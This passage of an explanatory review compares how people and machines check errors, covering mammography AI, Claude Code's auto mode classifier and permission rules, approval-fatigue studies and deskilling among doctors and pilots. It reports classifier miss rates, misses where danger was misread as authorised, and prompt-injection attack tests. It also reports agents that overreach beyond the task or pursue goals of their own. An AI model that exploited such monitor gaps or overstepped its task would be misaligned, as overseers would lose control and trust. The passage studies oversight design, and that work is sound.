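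So a first answer under this rule isn't the same as an unaided reading, which affects how to interpret the early successes. Freer and Ulissey's gain from 41 cancers to 49 compares what radiologists had found before and after seeing the program's marks. If they searched less carefully because they knew the marks were coming, they would have found some of those eight cancers had there been no program.

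### Findings that readers dropped after seeing the AI result

Current AI systems produce far fewer false marks, which removes the main weakness of the older programs. They also make it more tempting to drop a suspicion about something the machine has not flagged. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied this with mammograms from 758 women in Stockholm, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists followed the full Swedish procedure, with two separate readings and a discussion of anything either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with the AI system's score and marks on the screen from the start.

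With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, specificity rose from 67% to 86%, and average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. The table also shows the original screening decisions for the same women and the results of the AI system alone. The d′ values are calculated from the counts.

| Who judged the mammograms | Cancers caught (of 379) | Healthy women recalled or flagged (of 379) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
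| Original screening radiologists | 232 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 | 124 | 1.3 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 | 53 | 1.8 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 | 2.2 |

The AI system shifted the radiologists' threshold and also raised their d′. But the radiologists with AI still separated cancers from healthy breasts less well than the AI system did alone. They moved only part of the way towards its judgements. Similarly, Meyer and Kuchar found that people give good aids too little weight. The original radiologists' figure is not a fair comparison, because they knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, and their own recalls led to many of the diagnoses that later counted as cancers.

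Between the two sessions, the first and second readers changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168, 111 were correct and 57 dismissed a cancer. Readers more often dismissed subtle signs, such as distorted tissue structure, than obvious ones, such as calcium deposits. After the discussions, the radiologists missed 39 cancers with AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had previously missed.

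These numbers would look very different in real screening. With half the women ill, the radiologists recalled a third of the healthy ones, a rate no screening programme would accept, so there were many false alarms for the AI system to prevent. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had also set the system's threshold to match radiologists in ordinary screening, whose decisions would have changed less because they were already closer to it. No one read the images a second time without AI, so some of the changes may have happened only because people don't always judge the same image the same way twice.

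A more recent test had more favorable results. Twelve Dutch radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half with cancer, and spent more time on the areas with real lesions when they had AI support, according to *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, an account from the Radiological Society of North America. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* gives their accuracy as 0.97 with AI and 0.93 without. Accuracy here means the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Yet there was no evidence of a change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. The radiologists ranked the cases better with AI, but their decisions about whom to recall did not clearly improve.

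### Committing to a judgement first

The FDA's rule and Kunar's second experiment both make people commit to a judgement before they see any advice. The software records that judgement and only then shows the machine's result. Because the result can't influence the first judgement, the two checks are less likely to fail on the same cases. The software can also record every disagreement, which isn't possible when people see the advice from the start.

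A stricter version lets people add findings after seeing the advice but not withdraw any. In the Stockholm study, this would have kept the correct findings in the 57 readings where a radiologist withdrew a real cancer, but also the false alarms in the 111 where a radiologist rightly withdrew a suspicion. That trade-off might be worthwhile when half the women have cancer. In real screening, healthy women outnumber those with cancer by about 300 to one, so the rule would keep far more false alarms for each cancer it kept. It suits settings where false alarms are easy to resolve.

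Commitment also helps more when the machine is wrong more often. In Kunar's second experiment, it increased misses by five percentage points among cancers the machine had marked correctly. Among the remaining cancers, it reduced misses by somewhere between 15 and 28 points, depending on whether her published averages take account of how many images there were of each kind. At those rates, commitment reduces misses overall as long as the machine correctly marks fewer than about 75% to 85% of cancers. Kunar's imaginary machine marked 60%. Some current systems are near or above the break-even point, and with those it might be better to show the marks at once. The calculation rests on 20 students and assumes that they would treat a better machine in the same way, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

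Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's also takes longer. Kunar's participants took about 40% longer to give a second answer as well as the first. The delay could be greater for radiologists, because they would also lose the time that AI saves. If a radiologist must complete a 21-second unaided reading before seeing an AI result that would have cut the reading to 13 seconds, each examination takes at least eight seconds longer. That adds about 22 hours over 10,000 examinations.

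One design avoids most of this extra time. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues mention a system that runs in the background and intervenes only when the radiologist seems about to make an obvious mistake. The radiologist reads unaided and takes a second look only when the system disagrees. Kunar suggests that a third person could settle disagreements of this kind. But a radiologist who knows the system is there may still treat it as a safety net and search less of the image.

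## The view that machines should check single actions and people should review plans and exceptions

Having a person judge every case is slow but feasible in breast screening. It is much harder with coding agents. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 20 seconds each, 200 prompts would take more than an hour of careful reading, scattered across the working day. Few people seem to do that reading. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts in figures Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% in those from August. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes how participants became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time.

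Some builders of agents divide the checking between a classifier and the user according to the kind of question. On this view, the classifier should check each action for narrow questions, such as whether a command would destroy something. Such questions come up hundreds of times, and a classifier answers them as well at the end of a session as at the start. The user should review the plan before work begins, the exceptions the classifier can't settle, and the finished code, because the user is the best judge of whether the agent has understood the job, a broader question that comes up a few times.

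A decision about a plan also affects more than a decision about a single command. If a user corrects a plan based on a misunderstood request, the agent never runs the commands that would have followed. Developers also most often find that agents go wrong at the level of the plan. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason, though that may partly be because people overlook such commands.

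### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the best-documented system of this kind. Its two-stage classifier checks nearly every action except reading and edits inside the project. Anthropic gives it more than twenty rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping checks on shared systems. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user's messages authorise it. For example, a request to clean up some branches doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk.

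Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, misjudge what a command affects, follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for the first two, because it had real examples of them. A separate program scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent.

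The second stage reduces false alarms but misses more, and the limit of twenty blocks per session helps explain why Anthropic accepted this. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 checked actions at the first stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at the full classifier's 0.4%. With only the first stage, false alarms in long sessions would bring back the old stream of prompts to the user.

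The full classifier missed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's test set, or 17%. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. All 52 were actions that an Anthropic employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. It also can't support a comparison with human reviewers, since some of the actions were included because a person refused them.

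In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. This fits the argument for having people decide questions of intent, because the user could have corrected the mistake immediately. But auto mode doesn't refer these cases to the user, because it escalates only after repeated blocks and a miss produces no block.

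Auto mode's response to repeated blocks has changed since the launch. In an interactive session, it still hands over to the user at the same limits and resumes once the user approves the action. The user can also retry any blocked action manually. In an unattended run, where there is nobody to ask, the March version ended the run. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. People therefore no longer review exceptions as they arise in unattended runs, and can check only the finished work and the record.

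### Users' rules and the classifier

Claude Code also lets users write rules that allow or deny particular commands, or require the user's approval for them. It checks these rules before it runs the classifier. A rule that allows one test command does little harm, but a rule that allows every Python command covers almost anything a program can do, so the commands most able to cause damage would never reach the classifier.

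Such rules are common, and approval fatigue is probably one reason people write them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is very little checking.

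Claude Code suspends broad allow-rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when the session leaves that mode. Narrow allow-rules stay in force, as do deny-rules, which block commands in every mode, and ask-rules, which still produce a prompt. Users can therefore write rules that make the system as strict as they like, but each allow-rule can loosen it only slightly. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules is incomplete.

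Users can also state limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish its changes yet. The classifier blocks actions that would break such a limit, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time. Claude Code condenses long conversations, which can remove an early instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Unlike programmers, who had settled too many decisions in advance, people without a software background seem to settle too few. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 35 of them to set rules in advance for four kinds of action by a simulated assistant: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules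 and "allow" for only 10.

Yan suggests that a system could turn repeated approvals into narrow rules. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the system could propose a rule for that colleague and ask the user to confirm it. This would reduce the number of prompts, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. A rule based on such approvals would make careless decisions permanent, unless users considered the proposed rule more carefully than the prompts.

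### Anthropic's tests of August 2026

Anthropic published its main evidence for auto mode when it announced the new default. The table shows the two direct comparisons with manual approval and how detection changed over a session.

| What Anthropic measured | Manual approval | Auto mode | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | 13.6% | 89% | Paid testers, outside their own projects |
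| The same, from early in a session to after 50 or more prompts | About 17%, falling to about 5% | No change | Compares different testers |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | 6.3% | 2.4% | Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm |

The first two rows come from the test with planted commands. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. But they had no project of their own to protect, and may have cared mostly about finishing the job. The result is strong evidence that habitual approval catches little, but much weaker evidence about a developer reading a command that could damage their own company's database.

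Approval fatigue within a session is the natural explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but each tester met only one planted command, so the figures compare testers who met it early with different testers who met it late. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may include more people who click quickly. Fatigue within the session also can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. If a better design had kept everyone as alert as they were at the beginning, testers would still have missed most of the commands. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, and some may not have understood what they were reading.

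For the third comparison, Anthropic used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The rates of 6.3% and 2.4% cover harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the mode with the lower share could still have the higher rate of harm across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then 10,000 manual sessions would include 6.3 with serious unrequested harm, and 10,000 auto mode sessions would include 7.2. Anthropic's account doesn't give the flagging rates. The users who chose each mode may also have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. Agents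 in auto mode also work for longer without interruption and so have more chances per session to do harm, which could bias the comparison against auto mode.

Anthropic also had an outside AI safety company, Apollo Research, test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

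### Do people review plans more carefully?

The claim that people are better at reviewing plans depends heavily on one comparison. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible, but the two rates don't prove it.

One reason is that most commands deserve approval. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer to those was always to refuse. A plan, by contrast, gives the user many things to disagree with. The other reason is that rejecting a plan can simply mean asking for changes. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally makes no edits until the user approves. The user can accept the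 plan and let auto mode carry it out, accept it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Anyone who wants a different design or a smaller change takes the third option, so the 39% probably includes many ordinary revisions that have nothing to do with safety.

A better test would plant a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic planted harmful commands in prompts, and count how many people noticed. The August results include no such test. The rejection rates show that people engage with plans, but they don't measure how often people would notice a dangerous step.

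The difference may also come partly from how the two kinds of request are presented. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approval prompts usually show a raw command on one line, or in some products hardly any detail, while plans are among the most informative things an agent presents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. If people review plans better mainly because plans are readable, describing a command's effects in plain language might also improve the review of single actions.

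### What a good plan review leaves uncovered

An agent may not follow its plan, so someone still has to compare its work with the plan. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, many developers wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the original plan. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted this, compared with 34% of the others.

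Reviewing the finished code catches only some departures, because an agent can delete data or expose a password while it works and leave no sign of this in the code. People who review code carefully also don't necessarily review actions carefully. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents kept or examined a log of the agent's actions.

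People's careful review of agents' code doesn't extend to agents' actions. This seems to strengthen the case for machine checks on single actions, but it weakens the idea that people will catch whatever the machine lets through. Code review also has its own volume problem, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

The survey relies on developers' self-reports, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions because they were duplicates, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. The exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. One smaller finding is still useful for design. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the developer something concrete to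 check, but careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions closely.

Auto mode also partly conflicts with this view because it encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. If people are best at judging intent, questions about intent are the interruptions most worth keeping. The agent still asks when the user's instructions clearly call for it, but 57% of the developers in the survey wanted an agent to pause whenever instructions were ambiguous.

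### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No published independent study appears to have repeated Anthropic's comparison with the same product and kind of user. The closest is Yan's experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through one day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action, a second decided only on those a model had not already cleared, and the third set the advance rules described above.

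| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Time spent deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person, on every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model cleared some actions, the person decided the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's advance rules, with prompts where the rule was "ask" | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

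The model in the second group cleared eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones, so stopping those depended on the participant. Removing eight unnecessary prompts didn't make participants stricter. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

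Auto mode would instead have started by blocking the flagged actions and telling the agent to find another way. With the same model, this would have stopped all seven overreaching actions. It would also have stopped three of the eleven actions the user needed, at least until the agent found an alternative or the user stepped in. Asking a person about every flagged action avoids automatically blocking needed ones, but in Yan's experiment it let nearly half of the overreach through.

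Human approval can work better than it did in Anthropic's test. In Yan's study, participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The comparison is loose, but Yan's participants probably did better partly because the prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient. They also had little chance to form a habit of approving, because the whole task took about 11 minutes and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some of the overreach they let through was fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and the group blocked 68% of the rest.

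The group with advance rules did worst, mostly because participants who had chosen "ask" then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that came back to them as prompts. Before the simulation began, participants had said how the assistant should treat examples of the same actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said it should never take. Yan ran the study alone, in a simulation with no real consequences, and added participants to the rules group after the first round of recruitment. The result was similar among the first-round participants.

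Yan also cites a stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, which found that automated permission systems missed some harmful escalations when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. This agrees with Anthropic's own report that the misses involved uncertainty about what the user had authorised. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares auto mode with other approval systems, but runs auto mode's classifier on a different company's model, so it doesn't test the product Anthropic ships.

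### How other agents divide approvals

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines several approval modes with fixed policies and a sandbox built into the operating system, according to Yan. The sandbox limits what a command can reach no matter who approves it, so a bad approval does less damage. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI also distinguish between approving one action and approving actions for a whole session or longer. Like Claude Code's allow-rules, the longer approvals reduce the number of prompts but are risky if the user grants them too broadly.

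Codex also has a mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare it with auto mode in 72 scenarios where the agent read material containing hostile instructions, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models with auto mode on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The comparison is weak evidence about which approval system is better. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review removed about 70% of the successful attacks. Nearly all of the gap between the products comes from the underlying models, and Anthropic says the results mainly measure the models. OpenAI had also released a newer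 version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

### Risk tiers and high-stakes actions

Another way to choose what people see is to sort actions by how much harm they could do. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, easily reversed actions run without approval. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person. An automated filter first removes anything that plainly breaks policy, so reviewers see only the ambiguous cases. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

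Unlike routing by a classifier's confidence, the tiers let an organisation decide in advance that deleting a customer database always needs a person, even when the classifier is sure the deletion is fine. This deals with some of the classifier's confident mistakes, but only for kinds of action that someone thought to list. Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, is cruder than the guidance. In its supervised mode the user reviews every action, and in its autopilot mode the agent has full autonomy.

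The top tier works only if people review high-risk actions much better than they review ordinary prompts. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, while the classifier missed 11%. If people did no better on the most serious actions, letting them decide instead of the classifier would allow more harm. Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve each high-risk action is safer, because even a weak reviewer can stop something the classifier missed.

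AWS recommends showing reviewers a description of the action, an assessment of its impact, the history of the task and the agent's reasoning. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from its classifier, and that reasoning could mislead a person too. Reviewers could judge the action and its likely effects first and see the agent's explanation afterwards, as with the marks on mammograms.

Anthropic has extended auto mode while still advising against relying on it for the most serious work. It began as a preview on the Team plan, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that administrators there had to approve its use. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.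 By December, a later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in new versions of Claude Code, no longer limited to particular plans.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Some customers it has interviewed do this. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each command himself. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but turns it off when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

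These engineers choose their own exceptions, based on how much harm a mistake would do. They see far fewer prompts than before and know that the remaining ones matter, so they may well read them more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. However, Anthropic chose these customers to illustrate a product, and nobody has measured how many dangerous commands the engineers catch.

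## The view that human checking ability must be kept up for when machines fail

The engineers who turn off auto mode for work on live systems can do so because they already know how to check commands themselves. Supporters of the fourth view argue that this ability will fade once a machine does the routine checking, unless the organisation provides practice in some other way.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the argument. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about process plants and aircraft, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often including emergencies. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators have to take over, so they need more skill than usual when they are out of practice.

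She described how operators who only monitor lose both skill and knowledge. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Knowledge fades because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which a classroom course can't replace.

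These losses can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations would not have those skills. Human backup may therefore work well in the first years of automation but much less well once the staff have changed.

Her main remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impossible, they need practice on a simulator. No simulator can include a fault nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies instead of set responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures.

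### Why a better checker can leave people less able

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turn this concern into a model of what an organisation will choose to do. In the model, an organisation looks for a particular kind of error using three sources of evidence: what people without special training would notice, what trained skill adds, and what an automated checker adds. The sources are independent, and their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

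d′² = baseline + skill + checker.

The organisation also accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, which is 5% in the main illustration. The detection rate then follows from d′.

Adding evidence helps less when there is already a lot of it. For example, staff whose skill contributes 2.46 on this scale, with a baseline of 0.25, detect 50% of errors without any checker, and one more unit of skill would raise that to 61%. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, the same extra unit raises detection from 72% to 79%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it raises detection from 99.6% to 99.7%.

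Skill costs money, because it requires training and because work that people do by hand for practice is slower than automated work. A sensible organisation pays for more skill until additional skill would cost more than the errors it prevents. When the automated checker improves, some of the existing skill no longer justifies its cost, and the organisation stops paying to maintain it. Managers in the model foresee this loss of skill and accept it.

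This result requires human skill to add information while the checker is working. If people mattered only during outages, a better checker would not make their skill less valuable. The result also requires diminishing returns from extra evidence, which always occur in the model when the accepted false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. Under a stricter limit, skill and the checker can make each other more valuable when detection is below 50%, because most errors then fall short of the threshold for stopping a case and more evidence of either kind brings them closer to it. But if untrained staff can detect at least half of the errors with the checker's help, improving the checker still reduces investment in skill. Some real tools may not fit the model, because they give experts more to interpret and so make expertise more useful.

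Gan and Gan then simulate three organisations that differ only in their checker. Each organisation bears the full cost of missed errors and loses 15% of its skill per period without practice or training. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, in outages that average about eight periods. The table shows simulated results for an outage that follows a long period of normal operation, using parameters chosen for illustration.

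| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Detection at the start of an outage | Detection after 5 periods | Detection after 10 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When an outage begins, staff at the organisation with the best automated checker detect little more than the 12.6% that untrained people would. The organisation recovers quickly because new training takes effect after one period in this simulation. If training took longer to work, detection would stay low for longer.

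An organisation that bears only part of the harm has even less reason to maintain skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors at the start of an outage, while one that bears all of it detects 50%.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may decide that detection must stay above some minimum even when the automated checker fails. Its staff must then already be skilled at checking, because training that begins after the failure comes too late for the first decisions.

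Suppose the minimum requires a skill of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training starts to count four periods after the outage begins. Existing skill then has to cover the first decision and the next three. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, and so fail the requirement at every decision after the first. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, they must start with

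1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

If training took eight periods to count, they would need 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

The reserve is a margin above the minimum detection rate. If staff must detect at least 90% of errors throughout those four decisions, with 5% false alarms and no checker, they have to detect about 96% at the start. Training already under way reduces the margin needed. If it added 0.1 to skill each period, it would exactly replace the skill lost, and a starting level of 1 would be enough. The calculation leaves out any skill that staff may regain by checking by hand during the outage.

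Average availability is a poor guide to how much human checking ability an organisation needs in reserve. An automated checker that is down 20% of the time may fail often and briefly, or rarely and for weeks. A long outage gives skill more time to decay before help arrives, but it also gives new training more time to become useful. Gan and Gan leave it to each organisation to measure its own rate of skill loss and training delay, partly by testing staff on seeded cases without the checker.

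### The Polish colonoscopy study

The closest field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for marking possible growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was used. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

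| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection was higher on days with AI than on days without it, but no higher than before the system was introduced. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06, so the doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths.

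The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that this heavier workload, rather than AI, could have lowered detection. The later patients also included more men, which should have raised detection, but were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how many adenomas they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

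Chance may have contributed too. Detection fell most at the centre with the highest starting rate, dropping 12 points from 39.7%. This could partly be regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for why detection fell at all four centres.

Even if AI caused the decline, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and the decline appeared within about three months. They also still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. The number of unaided examinations fell only from 795 to 648, and the second figure excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a change in effort or attention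 could appear and disappear much faster than the skills Bainbridge discusses.

If the deskilling effect is real, regular practice with AI switched off, a popular remedy, may work only when doctors also get feedback on how they did. The Polish doctors already had many days without AI, and their detection fell on those days. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend such practice in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They also recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline.

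Van de Sande and colleagues don't think such a decline is necessarily bad. Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or to deciding what a growth is. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the machine is absent or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to this and other letters, described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

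### Newer colonoscopy studies

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

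| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland.

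Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. An effect on habits or attention could have faded by then. The Norwegian figures also average over the whole period after AI was removed, often 100 or more colonoscopies per doctor, and could hide a brief dip at the start, which is what matters most in an outage. The experienced doctors may also have had little to lose, since AI had not improved their detection.

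Another long-term study, by Okumura and colleagues, mixed examinations with and without AI, as in Poland. According to *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), however, detection held up with no evidence of deskilling, and doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance when AI was off. Pedersen and colleagues note that the study lasted three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

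One result is encouraging for the next generation. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had first trained with AI later performed better-quality colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so it can't settle whether people who have never worked without a machine can learn to do so.

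### Skill loss in airline pilots

Gan and Gan summarise the longer record from aviation. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. A broader review by Arthur and colleagues (1998) likewise found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones when unused. This is a concern for people who check the work of AI systems, because checking is almost entirely cognitive.

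Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. But the researchers did not assign pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

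In 2013, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded to a rise in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA could not readily determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not easily tell whether they were practising more. It also had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient without it.

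### Required practice for reactor operators and pilots

Some American rules go further and set a minimum amount of recent work, which Gan and Gan describe as a practice floor.

| | Licensed reactor operators | Airline pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
| If they fall short | 40 hours of supervised shift work before they resume | They may not serve as pilots until they meet the minimum |

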